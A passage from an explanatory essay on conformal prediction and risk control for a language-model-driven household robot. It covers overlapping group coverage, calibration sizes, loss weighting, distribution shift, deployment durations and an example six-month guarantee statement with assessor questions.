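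Barber and colleagues prove that this apparent waste is essentially unavoidable for any method with the same guarantee. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports that researchers have found similar difficulties for other relaxed versions of the goal. An owner who wants useful sets has to give up protection for groups that nobody has named.

### Coverage for named groups

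Separate thresholds work well if the groups don't overlap, but real groups often do. For example, a laundry request from the grandparent belongs to both the grandparent group and the laundry group. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) defines the goal for overlapping groups as reaching the target coverage in each one.

The robot can achieve this by using the highest threshold among the task's groups. If laundry needs 0.85 and the grandparent's requests need 0.80, it uses 0.85 for the grandparent's laundry. This is safe, but the robot asks extra questions. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* discusses a less cautious approach, which fits the threshold as a sum of contributions from the groups, and develops a version with tighter guarantees.

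Small groups remain a problem because each group needs enough labels of its own. The grandparent makes 15% of the requests, which gives 60 of the 400 scenarios. With the 99% guarantee, the threshold for these requests would be the 58th smallest of the 60 scores, and average coverage would be 0.95. To be 99% sure that ten groups all meet the coverage target, the owner needs at least 43 labels from each. A group that makes up 2% of the tasks would take 215 days to supply 43 labels, even if every task were labeled.

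Multivalid methods extend group coverage to thresholds that are adjusted online. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) requires coverage to be close to the target within every group and at each threshold the robot uses. This rules out the useless strategy of offering every option on 85% of tasks and none on the rest, because coverage would be 100% at one threshold and zero at the other. Coverage is still hard to verify from short records. Even if a group's true coverage is exactly 85%, its observed coverage over 30 tasks has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

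The group coverage results in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) apply only to groups that don't depend on the current prediction. That includes the grandparent's requests but excludes the tasks the robot did without asking, which a family may care about most.

*ELLIPSE* (2026) tests a multivalid method on a robot that predicts waypoints on staircases. The method came closer to the 90% coverage target than the others did, but it needed information that isn't available during deployment. A household robot has the same problem on tasks it does without asking for help.

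### When a burn counts more than a broken cup

Coverage counts every miss equally. Conformal risk control instead assigns each mistake a loss, a number that measures how bad it is, and limits the average loss. The owner might assign a loss of 1 to a burn, 0.1 to a broken cup and 0.01 to a misplaced sock, and set a target average loss of 0.01 per task.

Calibration uses the lowest threshold at which

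(sum of the losses in the calibration set + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ 0.01.

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new task. With 400 scenarios, the losses can total at most 3.01. One burn, 15 broken cups and 50 misplaced socks would total 3.0. Those 66 misses are more than the ordinary 15% threshold allows, but most are harmless.

Serious harm can still occur when the average loss meets its target. A target of 0.01 allows a total loss of 3 in a month of 300 tasks, which could be three burns. An owner who finds this unacceptable can calibrate a separate limit for burns. A limit of one burn per 1,000 tasks needs at least 999 calibration scenarios and still allows three or four burns a year.

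The standard proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss, but the actual harm a robot does can break this rule. Suppose the owner wants the plastic bowl in the microwave, but the model ranks the metal one higher. At a very low threshold, the set is empty, so the robot asks. At a slightly higher threshold, the set contains only the metal bowl, and the robot may start a fire. At an even higher threshold, the set contains both bowls, so the robot asks again. The owner can avoid this problem by defining the loss as the harm of the model's top-ranked action whenever the set leaves out the right one, even if the robot would have asked.

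*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability rather than monotonicity. Stability roughly means that leaving out one calibration case hardly changes the result. Non-monotonic losses can therefore still have a guarantee, with an allowance for any instability. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in R2-VLA by testing every candidate threshold separately.

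Ordinary risk control also assumes that new tasks are exchangeable with the calibration tasks. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends risk control to distribution shift by weighting the calibration losses, much as weighted conformal prediction weights scores. Large weights cause the same problems in both methods, and a full guarantee with estimated weights needs further proof.

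Low targets are especially vulnerable to unmeasured shifts. The average loss can rise by as much as the largest loss times the total variation distance. If the target is 0.01, the largest loss is 1, and 5% of the tasks are new, the average loss could rise from 0.01 to 0.06, six times the target.

### How long the tests have lasted

| Test | Setting | Length | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | A real arm sorting toy food | 50 trials | Correct plans, completed tasks, help rate |
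| ConformalDAgger | A real arm wiping a whiteboard | 25 runs before retraining | Requests for help, quality of the new movement |
| R2-VLA | A simulated arm | 1,000 runs for each group of tasks | Completed tasks, help rate |
| CoBots | Mobile robots in office buildings | Three years, over 1,000 km | Navigation and service, without conformal sets |

The household robot would do 50 tasks in five days. The R2-VLA runs correspond to 100 days of work for each group, but they took place in a simulator with a fixed set of evaluation tasks.

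No one seems to have published measurements of a robot's coverage over weeks or months in the field. The closest precedent in duration is the deployment described in *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and Coltin), whose robots asked people for help when they reached their limits. That deployment shows that robots that ask for help can work for years, but not that a calibrated threshold stays valid that long. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) describes long real-world deployments of autonomous robots as rare.

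*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal thresholds to detect failures of a two-armed robot. It states that the guarantees don't strictly hold in deployment, because surroundings and operators change, hardware wears and sensors drift. Long deployments therefore need adaptive calibration or new thresholds.

Home robots are also at an early stage. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites Figure AI's evaluation of its robot in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robot completed 56% of whole tasks. The company counted every run that needed a safety intervention as a failure. Another home robot, 1X's NEO, still relies on a remote operator for most tasks. For such robots, failures of movement, which coverage doesn't measure, may matter more than wrong choices.

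A field trial of coverage would be feasible. If every task were labeled, estimating one robot's average coverage to within two percentage points would take about four months.

### A statement for the household robot after six months

Suppose it is day 180, and laundry jumped from 10% to 40% of the tasks on day 41, raising the miss rate from 11.7% to 22.8%. The robot audits a random tenth of its tasks and asks more often when the evidence looks suspicious. The alarm went off on day 130. The robot then asked about every task for 40 days, collected 400 labels and started using a new threshold on day 171.

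Over the six months, the robot has missed on about 263 of 1,800 tasks, or 14.6%. The manufacturer could truthfully report that the average met the target, although more than a fifth of the choices were wrong for three months. The low average is partly due to the 40 days on which the robot asked about everything. A more useful statement would be:

> From day 171, the robot chooses the right action, alone or with help, on at least 85% of its tasks on average. The family should expect about 33 wrong choices a month, and the long-run average should not exceed 45. These figures don't include failed movements or wrong answers from the family. The threshold comes from 400 tasks that the family labelled on days 131 to 170, and there is a 1% risk that this sample was misleading. The guarantee assumes that tasks are independent and that the mix of tasks, the family's wishes, the language model, its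 prompt and its memory stay as they were on those days. If up to 5% of the tasks change, the guaranteed rate falls to 80%. The 85% applies to all tasks together. On the labelled tasks, the threshold covers 97% of kitchen tasks but only 77% of laundry. The robot missed its target from day 41 to day 130, when random audits found 21 wrong choices in 90 tasks, or 23%, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 15% to 33%. This statement ends on day 245, or earlier if the alarm goes off or someone changes the model, prompt or memory.

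The end date assumes that the tasks change by at most 2% a month, which would use up the 5% allowance in two and a half months. The estimate for the bad period may be slightly high, because the period ended when enough misses had triggered the alarm.

The family may not accept 77% coverage on laundry. It has 160 laundry labels, enough to set a separate laundry threshold with the 99% guarantee. That threshold would be the 147th smallest laundry score, while the common threshold is only the 124th smallest. Average coverage on laundry would rise to about 91%, and the robot would ask more questions about laundry.

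An assessor should ask the following questions about such a statement:

- Does the percentage count correct choices or completed tasks?
- How often did the robot ask for help? A robot that asks about everything can meet any coverage target.
- What was the worst month, and how did each user, room and type of task fare? Groups with too few labels for a figure of their own should appear by name.
- How did the owner get labels for tasks the robot did without asking, and did every such task have a known chance of an audit?
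- How reliable were the people's answers, and how did anyone check them?
- Did the owner use the calibration tasks to choose the prompt, or add them to the robot's memory?
- Did the family behave normally while the robot was collecting labels? People may phrase requests more clearly, or make fewer of them, when a robot asks about everything.
- How many recalibrations does the stated confidence cover? Two calibrations with a 1% risk each have up to a 2% risk that at least one was misleading.
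- How bad could the robot become before the alarm went off? Even with a well-chosen bet, a rise in the miss rate to 20% takes about 500 labelled tasks to detect. If only a tenth of the tasks have labels, that is almost 17 months, and the statement would have ended long before.
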